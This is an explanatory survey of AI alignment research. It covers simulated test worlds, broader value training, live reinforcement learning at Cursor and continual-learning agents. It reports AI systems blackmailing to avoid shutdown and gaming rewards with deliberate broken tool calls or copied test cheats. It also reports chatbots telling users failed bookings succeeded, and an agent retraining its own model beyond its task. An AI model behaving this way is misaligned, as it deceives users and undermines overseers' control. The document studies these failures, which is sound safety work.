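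This objection does not imply that experiments are useless or that alignment is impossible. In the list MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not call any of the difficulties impossible to solve given a hundred years and unlimited retries. A commenter on a later post about the problem, *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, parodied critics who keep answering as though Yudkowsky had denied that people can learn from experiments. Another commenter distinguished the post's subject, the claim that a failure would be irreversible, from the reasons Yudkowsky had given elsewhere for expecting the problem to be very hard.

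Cannell proposes testing AI in a simulated world, or simbox, so that developers can try again after a failure. An agent with absolute power over a simbox is dangerous to everybody in it, but its developers can stop the simulation and run it again. This is probably the best idea in the proposal because, unlike ordinary tests, in which people could stop the AI, a simbox could show how it behaves when nobody around it can.

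A critic replied that if the simulated agents fall short of AGI, a sharp left turn could still occur later, when more capable agents use the same design. If they are AGI, the critic argued, containing them has to work the first time, so developers would still face a critical first try. Cannell again replied that an agent unaware of the simulation could not escape it. He also thought that using a proven design would mostly mean running the same code in the real world, although developers would still have to decide whose values the AI should serve.

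A simbox would reduce the shift but not remove it. Developers could learn a lot about how agents of a given design behave once they have power, but less about how those agents behave when they can also copy themselves, read their own code and deal with the people who built them. Another approach is to avoid a single critical try by making sure that no one system is ever in a position to take over.

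### Two ways to broaden training

Herd, who spent about two decades in a laboratory that used neural networks to model the brain, uses forks to explain the problem. In this analogy, a network's training examples form an island. A new fork of a familiar design is near the shore, and the network will probably recognise it. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training examples on every side. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because it is otherwise ordinary. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea.

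Herd thinks most tests of AI values use situations close to those the AI was trained on. Someone who trains a chatbot and hopes its good behaviour will extend to running the world is relying on it to behave well in situations much less like its training.

One way to enlarge the island is to include more types of decision. Herd gives three examples:

- A user argues convincingly that a disaster will follow unless the model helps to copy its own weights out of its developer's control.
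- A strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal is not to be a helpful assistant.
- The model realises that it could influence the people around it so that the world runs in a way nearly everyone would prefer.

Developers can also vary the context of a decision, such as the length of the conversation, the surrounding details and how much the model may reason before it answers. These should make no difference to what is right, so developers would vary them for the same reason that OpenAI varied the physics for its robot hand. Herd cites an earlier case, from 2016, in which varying the walls, lighting and furniture in a simulator greatly improved a drone's performance in real buildings.

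Training on more kinds of decisions and training in more kinds of settings correct different mistakes. A model that has refused to escape in a thousand varied stories may still have learned nothing about whether to take power with good intentions. If it has practised both decisions but only in chat, it may handle them differently in the middle of a long task. Herd would have a program generate scenarios designed to expose the model's mistakes, then use them in reinforcement learning. These scenarios could be a small share of the training, so the extra cost might be low.

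The CoinRun results give this some support, since a few informative levels were enough to change what the agent learned. But CoinRun's developers knew that the agent was supposed to get the coin, while some of Herd's cases have no agreed answer. For example, an otherwise excellent model might one day notice that humans are only a tiny fraction of the beings it could help, and its developers would have to decide in advance what it should conclude. Herd thinks that following instructions from particular people is more clearly defined than most values and would be easier to teach.

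Herd does not expect broader training to solve alignment alone. Like regret-based training, broader training helps little with options the AI invents itself, except where what the AI learned in training carries over to them. It also does not directly address an AI that has developed its own objective and behaves well in training for other reasons.

### When training on goals amounts to a lie

Herd's proposal includes training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals, which Herd worries could backfire. Suppose developers trained a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason extremely well, then, as a last step, trained it to conclude that it was a helpful assistant that would never seek power. Herd expects that a strong reasoner would eventually decide it had been mistaken about its goals.

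No company is likely to do anything so crude, but real training mixes several aims. Developers want models to follow instructions, work out what users prefer, keep users engaged and solve hard problems. A model that examined its own behaviour might find evidence for a goal other than the one in its instructions. Herd points out that nobody seems to know what a "true goal" would be in a system this messy, or whether it has one. If there is no strong case for a different goal, training could legitimately lead the model to settle on the intended one. Otherwise, the effect of the training may be superficial and wear off during use.

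A model may also recognise that a story about escaping from its developer is an exercise, and learn to refuse only in exercises of that type. Varying the contexts makes this habit harder to learn, but the model could still learn to recognise whatever the contexts have in common.

A simbox relies even more on deception, because its agents have a false picture of their whole world. Cannell can accept this because these agents never reach the real world. But Herd's training would shape the model that people use, so its lessons must still persuade the model after it learns how it was made.

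### Advice that changed how Claude acted

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did this and which kinds of training would stop it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's harmlessness training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools that let the model act. Given tools and a dramatic situation, the model seems to have fallen back on the behavior of AIs in the fiction it was trained on. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

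The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
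| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of almost exactly the right behaviour made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, even though in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

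To create the conversations, a Claude model drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. When the researchers left out the rewriting but kept the same subject, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many showed an AI calmly handling a difficult conversation. They do not know whether the calmness mattered or any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

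One of their experiments comes close to testing Herd's second kind of breadth. They added varied instructions and tool descriptions to ordinary conversations containing harmful requests, without changing the requests. Although the tools were useless for the task, training on the altered conversations produced a small but significant improvement in the scenarios where the model could act.

These results are good evidence that values can carry over from one kind of situation to a fairly different one, and that explanations help. They are encouraging for Herd and for Millidge's view that a model can learn what people value from what it has read. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it did not test the Goodfire author's worry that training for success at long tasks would weaken the model's values.

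Narrow training can mislead developers about how safe a model is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

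### Values in unfamiliar dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) tested whether language models can learn a moral framework and apply it to new cases. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them both for making the decision the framework recommends and for reasoning in its terms. On unfamiliar scenarios, a normalised score for agreement with the framework rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall welfare, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties and rules.

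The framework carried over, although less strongly for deontology. But the two theories sometimes recommend opposite actions, so they cannot both be right in every new case. The experiment shows that developers can teach a model to apply the values they choose, which makes a poor choice of values matter more.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model towards a constitution from the beginning of pretraining. One test used two-choice moral dilemmas whose scenarios and values were never targets of the training. Each choice favours some values over others, and the results give a ranking of sixteen values. Two versions of the model had clearly distinctive priorities, so the training seems to have influenced choices it did not directly cover, though not necessarily for the better.

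The test also measures the model's preference by the probability it gives to each option, because models sometimes refuse to choose. This is a sensible way to measure what a model favours in a written test, but it is less informative about what the model will do. Mythos 5, for example, said that an attack would harm a real person and then carried on with it.

Anthropic's results have the same limitation on a larger scale. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the company had used their methods on every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail tests. These models presumably included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which later attacked real organisations in hacking exercises. The values learned from giving advice carried over to the fictional office in the blackmail tests, but not reliably to an impossible task lasting many hours.

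Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests covered only a finite set of failures. They also did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training environments encouraged it. To prevent this, developers would need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution, including those for ordinary work.

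## A coding model trained on its live users

A simbox and a broader training set are both meant to make training more like the world a model will later act in. Developers can also train the model directly in that world. In March 2026, the company behind Cursor, a tool in which an AI model edits a programmer's files and runs commands, described training its own model, Composer, this way. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the tool is now called Grok Build.

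Most of Composer's training still happens in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated coding sessions that give the model the same tools as the real product. The simulated computer can be very realistic, because a software project is much easier to copy than the physical world a robot moves in. The person giving the instructions is harder to simulate, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Real requests are often vague. In Cursor's test set, which comes from its engineers' real sessions, the median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests. Developers can train a second model to play the user, but its mistakes then become part of the simulation.

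Live training also removes a difference between training and real use that the model can exploit. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that the model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks that have earned it reward there.

### The five-hour cycle

Each round of live training goes like this:

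1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond to its work.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses these rewards to update the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of automated tests, which look for anything that has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the next round begins.

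This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because the method improves a model by training it on examples of its own behaviour. After an update, the old sessions come from a slightly different model, and training on them for too long can strengthen a habit past the point where it helps.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If c is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, showing it earns on average

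0.75c − 0.25(1 − c) = c − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when c is above 25%. The real reward was more complicated, but the result fit this prediction. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

For Composer, Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Live training of Composer 1.5 produced these changes:

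| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, but they come from people doing real work. They are hard to interpret, partly because Cassano would not describe Composer's reward beyond saying that it uses signs of whether a user was happy or sad with the model's work. If the reward includes the first two measures, the test shows that training raised what it was meant to raise. The code itself may not have improved as much, since an edit can stay in a project simply because nobody has found the bug in it yet.

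Live training can't replace the simulator, either. Cassano pointed out that people won't use a bad model, so a model has to be good before it can get any feedback from them. In simulation, developers can also let a model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a live user gives it only one try. Failed attempts in live training also waste the user's time, not just computing time.

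### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer exploited at least two faults in the live reward. The first was that Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call (tool calls are the commands a model uses to read files or run programs). When Composer was likely to fail at a task, it learned to make a broken call on purpose to avoid a negative reward.

A hypothetical example shows why a broken call could be the model's better option. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Cursor discarded examples with broken calls, so a broken call scores 0. The model need not have reasoned this out. Each failure makes an honest attempt at such tasks a little less likely, but nothing makes a broken call less likely, so broken calls gradually replace honest attempts. Cursor fixed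 this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, making an honest attempt the better choice again.

The second fault was harder to spot because programmers want a model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Under Tab's reward, making a suggestion becomes the better choice once c passes 25%, but a quirk in Composer's reward, which Cursor has not explained, removed any such threshold. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change in its monitoring and rewrote the reward.

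There may be no correct rate of asking users questions that a new reward could target. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company now tests whether a model questions users, and trusts decisions they have confirmed, at the right times. He also said that different users want different things.

In both faults, the model was doing what its reward favoured in real sessions, so neither was goal misgeneralization. Live training had removed the gap between the training environment and the deployment world, but the scoring was still wrong.

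### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. They argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but users who are trying to finish something will notice that it isn't finished, so each attempted hack helps Cursor find a flaw in its training system.

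Some cheating disappears in real work. Robinson reported that Cursor's agents had searched a project's saved history for the solution to a test problem and looked online for copies of the answers. These methods work when somebody has already solved the problem, but they are much less useful for fixing a new bug.

But Cursor's two examples are weak evidence for the claim. Cursor says it found the clarifying questions through monitoring, and it doesn't mention any user reporting either hack. Engineers catch odd behaviour in simulation in much the same way. While training Composer 2 in simulation, they noticed it leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and, at times, using only the terminal, so they added rewards to discourage such habits. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. This is also true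 of a simulation with a perfect reward, and both hacks happened because the reward was imperfect.

The claim fails when users can't see the harm. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit that breaks the program will probably annoy the user in that time, but one that leaves a security hole may work without trouble for a year and count as a success. The cleaning robot would have the same problem if it trained in real homes, even ones with many rugs, and the owners judged it only by how the floor looked.

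Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this failure in an experiment described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users who wanted to book things such as flights. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip.

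In another of their experiments, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average ratings would hide this. If approval among the 2% rose from 50% to 90% and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

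Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find a small group of users who reward such behaviour, but these users were language models, so the results don't establish how often real people would reward it.

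### Users who reward flattery

Sometimes users see exactly what a model is doing and like it. Meta, which runs the Meta AI chatbot, tested this on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight in one, a small weight in another and a larger weight in the third.

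In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions. Helpfulness fell further with the larger weight, so anyone choosing a version by hearts alone in an A/B test would have picked the one with the worst helpfulness score. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

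OpenAI made a similar mistake with far more users. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

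The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the process took about 24 hours.

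This partly supports Cursor's approach. Within three days, wider use exposed a problem that testing before release had missed, and user feedback was among the signs OpenAI was watching. But the ratings had also helped to cause the problem, and somebody had to decide that the praise was misleading. OpenAI was releasing updates every few months, whereas at five hours a round, three days allows about fourteen new versions, each trained on reactions to the last.

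In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, but it may not help someone who stays happy for years with an adviser who always agrees.

### Whether continued training is a remedy

The case for live training extends beyond Cursor. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a deployed system should keep learning whenever its world is too complex to master in advance and it still receives a reliable reward. The world changes, people change what they want from the system, and events occur that were missing from training. The system's own actions also change its world. For example, when the ride-hailing company Lyft sends a driver to a passenger, that driver is no longer available elsewhere. Lyft began updating its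 matching system from live results in 2021 and earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

A simulated pendulum shows how performance can suffer when learning stops. A controller has to swing a rod upright while rust makes the hinge stiffer. Copies that stopped learning early on had never learned to push hard enough and got worse as the rust built up, while the controller that kept learning stayed close to its best performance.

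One objection is that a fixed system is safer because it can be tested thoroughly. They reply that its tests go out of date as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learner misbehaves. This is a fair answer for any system that stays in use for long. But the pendulum experiment shows only that continued training preserves skill. Its reward was correct throughout, so it could not have revealed a wrong goal.

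Ngo and colleagues had anticipated the argument. They agree that further training could adapt a system to new conditions, but say it would not end distribution shift, because both the world and the system keep changing. Their example is an agent that cut down its whole forest before it learned to leave some trees standing. For them, the question is whether training corrects bad behaviour before that behaviour does unacceptable harm or becomes too hard to correct.

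Both sides therefore agree that the shift never ends. Behdin and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep training, and Ngo and colleagues treat it as a reason not to rely on training alone. These are compatible, and a rough calculation shows how. If new faults appear at a rate of r per day and each lasts T days before somebody corrects it, the average number of live faults at any moment is

r × T.

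If one new fault appears every ten days, an average of about 0.02 faults are live at any time when each takes five hours to correct, and 0.3 when each takes three days. Faster training reduces this average but never brings it to zero. That is good enough for a coding assistant whose mistakes people can undo, but not for a system in which one fault could be catastrophic. If nobody can see a fault, the correction time T has no limit, however often the developers release a new version.

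The question is then how often rewards are reliable. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to reliable rewards. They give the example of a Roomba, which can be scored on everything it does in a factory fitted with instruments but gets only patchy feedback in a home. They also count click-through rates and acceptance rates as reliable feedback, which looks too generous given the examples of the hearts and the thumbs-up ratings. A click often shows only that something was tempting, whereas a completed taxi ride is a fairly good sign that the passenger got what they wanted.

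A reliable reward can also become less reliable over time. Ngo and colleagues warn that a system's outputs can change people's beliefs and actions, which then shape the data it learns from next. They thought such effects were small in existing systems but would grow as more capable ones trained on live use. For example, a programmer who has come to trust Composer may stop reading its edits before accepting them. Cursor would still record the acceptances, but they would no longer show that anyone had checked the code.

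## Language-model agents that keep learning after release

Cursor's engineers decide what Composer learns from its users, and they test each new version before releasing it. An agent can also change without any decision by its developer, for example by saving a note about a customer's preferences and rereading it the next day. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of online essays about large language model (LLM) agents, considers how such learning could affect their safety. The third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's values could change while people are using it and explains why tests done before release would then be less informative.

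Much of this is forecasting. Researchers have measured some related effects, but mostly in artificial tasks. They measured cheating and the loss of refusals, which are easier to measure than values.

### The parts of an agent that can change

An agent is more than its weights, and five parts of it can change after release:

- The weights change if somebody trains the model further.
- The context is the text the model is working on. It grows during a task and usually disappears afterwards.
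- Stored memories are notes and records that the agent saves and can bring back into its context later.
- The surrounding software decides when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with its answers.
- Tools are programs the agent can run, including ones it has written itself or found online.

Stored memories are already in common use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a text file called CLAUDE.md, which several copies working on the same task can share. ChatGPT can recall a user's name from an earlier conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses that a system using this kind of memory only looks up information, and its weights don't change. When the article came out in January, the leading companies still updated their models' weights in occasional, separate steps.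 Cursor's five-hour cycle, announced two months later, makes those steps much shorter.

Continually changing the weights is harder because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or put the new learning in separate parts of the network.

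Some experiments let the model update itself. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports on a November paper by a team led by Jiajun Fan. The team gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers and the means to run itself. The model found an internal pattern that separated the maths answers it had finished from those where it ran out of room, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had never seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the paper as a major turning point. But the edit corrected the model's tendency to run on too long, which is closer to a repair than to learning a new subject.

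An agent with access to model weights, training tools and a way to install the result may also become a continual learner even if its developers did not plan for it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent, given a routine maintenance task, retrained the open model behind the application it was maintaining and put the new version into service. Its instructions had not mentioned training. Future copies of the agent ran on the same model, so the retraining changed them too. Irregular also showed that this kind of training can remove a model's refusals.

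### What the job rewards

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add ones that teach good behaviour. An agent that keeps learning after release learns whatever its work rewards, and nobody chose that work for its effect on the agent's character. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to how jobs change people. Lawyers and consultants who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation.

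The essay's example from AI research is an agent that learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. This differs from Composer's broken tool calls, where the reward failed to measure what users wanted. The student presumably wanted work that would pass as his own, so an agent trained on a perfect measure of his satisfaction would still have learned to provide it.

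How far such an agent drifts depends on how much its updates can change it. The essay expresses cautious hope that better character training, which teaches a model the values and manner its developer wants, will make those traits harder to change.

### Reflection

An agent could also change its values by thinking about them. One version of this is what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian. People find the new principle attractive because it covers most of the old intuitions and also answers questions that those intuitions didn't. It might lead someone to care about animals or, in an extreme form that counts only suffering, to conclude that killing everybody would be an improvement.

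It is not obvious that an agent would reflect on its goals at all. The essay gives several reasons to expect it:

- Working out how to reach a goal often means asking whether some smaller goal is worth pursuing, so the habit of questioning goals is useful.
- A model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where it can't be all three, and may settle them by ranking one above the others.
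- Developers may ask for reflection. Anthropic's constitution expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- A new picture of the world can unsettle old values. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to think that personal identity is nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness was an illusion would face a similar problem.

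This is conjecture, and the essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree. An agent might question its methods but never its highest goals, or its original values might be good enough to survive the questioning. With continual learning, an agent can save its conclusions and start from them next time, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the chat ends. If a conclusion is bad, there may be no equivalent of the collapsing bridge to reveal the mistake.

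### Spread between agents

If many copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's conclusion can reach all the others without any person passing it on. Something similar already happens through users. Some chatbot personas have persuaded them to post "seed prompts" online, which help other people call up the same persona.

The essay relies here on an argument by Alex Mallen, who thinks some values would spread better than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to future copies, so that they can work towards it too. An agent that likes tidy code has much less reason to spread that preference. The values most likely to spread would therefore be among the more dangerous ones, even if they were rare at first. The three processes can also build on one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting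 on it, and write the principle where other agents will read it.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers the spread of misalignment during deployment the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning. Its real-world example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The episode shows that an odd trait can spread while a model is in public use, but it isn't evidence that a model tried to spread one.

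### An experiment on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a large study of how cheating passes between agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

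Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because agents were more likely to see cheats on problems where cheating was easy or tempting. In a cleaner test, Vaid planted the cheats in the record, and the effect was still large. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

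Luna seldom cheated alone, but its starting rate in a team was 44%. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence was therefore enough to start the cheating, even when agents had no example of cheating to follow.

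Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after the review cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to get past the test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the cheat was already recorded as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

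Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

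The models' weights never changed, and in this experiment the habit of cheating mostly did not outlast the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats were stored in a permanent memory or used to train a later model.

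### Memories that weakened refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents whose weights, memories, tools or surrounding software can change. In one experiment, a coding agent did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful programs. In another, an automatic procedure rearranged the software around a different model to improve its scores on programming problems. The final version made three attempts at each problem and combined them.

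| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After | After adding a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Surrounding software | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Neither change was related to harmful requests. In the second case, the step that combined the three attempts favored detailed answers, so it chose working malware over a harmless mock-up. The cautions were single instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. They reduced the damage, but most of it remained.

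Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In related tests, the researchers wrote the agent's history themselves. One medical agent, given a history of succeeding by reassuring people, advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of such cases, several leading models chose the action that had scored well before over the one the person needed. They never did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, these figures measure how easily an agent learns a bad lesson, not how often it would learn one in real work.

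The results on tools are weaker evidence of a change in the agent. Agents first had the chance to write a tool during a harmless task, then received a similar task that was security-sensitive. They handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. Careless programming would explain most of these failures without any drift in the agent.

### Fine-tuning that weakened refusals

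Changes to a model's weights can make it less safe, just as memories can. Shao and colleagues tested the Absolute Zero models, which had trained themselves on their own programming puzzles, and found that every one had become less safe. When the researchers repeated the self-training and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually rather than collapsing suddenly as the refund agent's had. At least some of these models had started without the safety training that companies give to released chatbots, so they had less safety to lose.

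Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took three small open models that had safety training and fine-tuned each on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage, they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Qwen2.5's compliance rate rose from 2.1% before fine-tuning to an average of 36.7% across the four stages, and Llama 3.1's rose from 3.2% to an average of 44.2%. The third model, Qwen3, averaged 16.6%.

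Some of this was deliberate, since the team put the general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals. But the choice of examples within each set also made a large difference. The researchers calculated each example's gradient, which is roughly how strongly the example pushes the weights to change. The examples with the largest gradients did the most harm. Many were questions with very short answers, which clashed with the models' habit of answering at length. An example can therefore weaken a model's refusals even if its subject is harmless.

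Bach and colleagues then trained only on one fifth of the examples, those closest to the middle of the range. The average rates fell to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. Training on a random fifth gave 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so the smaller amount of training explains only part of the improvement. The selection increases the computation required by about half, and the models were still less safe after training than before it.

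These experiments measured real drift, but of a narrow kind. The data came from fixed collections rather than live work, and the largest of the three models has about 8 billion weights. A model that stops refusing may also have lost a habit without acquiring a new aim, which would be closer to forgetting than to the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralization.

### Bounded and readable updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers all these risks much worse if updates are unbounded and unreadable. Updates are unbounded if, over time, they can move the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. They are unreadable if people cannot tell what the agent has learned. Notes in plain language are usually more bounded and more readable than changes to the weights, but both properties are matters of degree. A small change to the weights can be bounded,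 and researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes.

Suppose the customer service agent had written "refunds get high ratings" in a file. A supervisor could undo the lesson by finding the line and deleting it. A filter could block such lines before the agent saved them. If the same lesson were in the model's weights, nobody would know where to look. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing it to brain surgery. The company could restore an old copy of the model, but it would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

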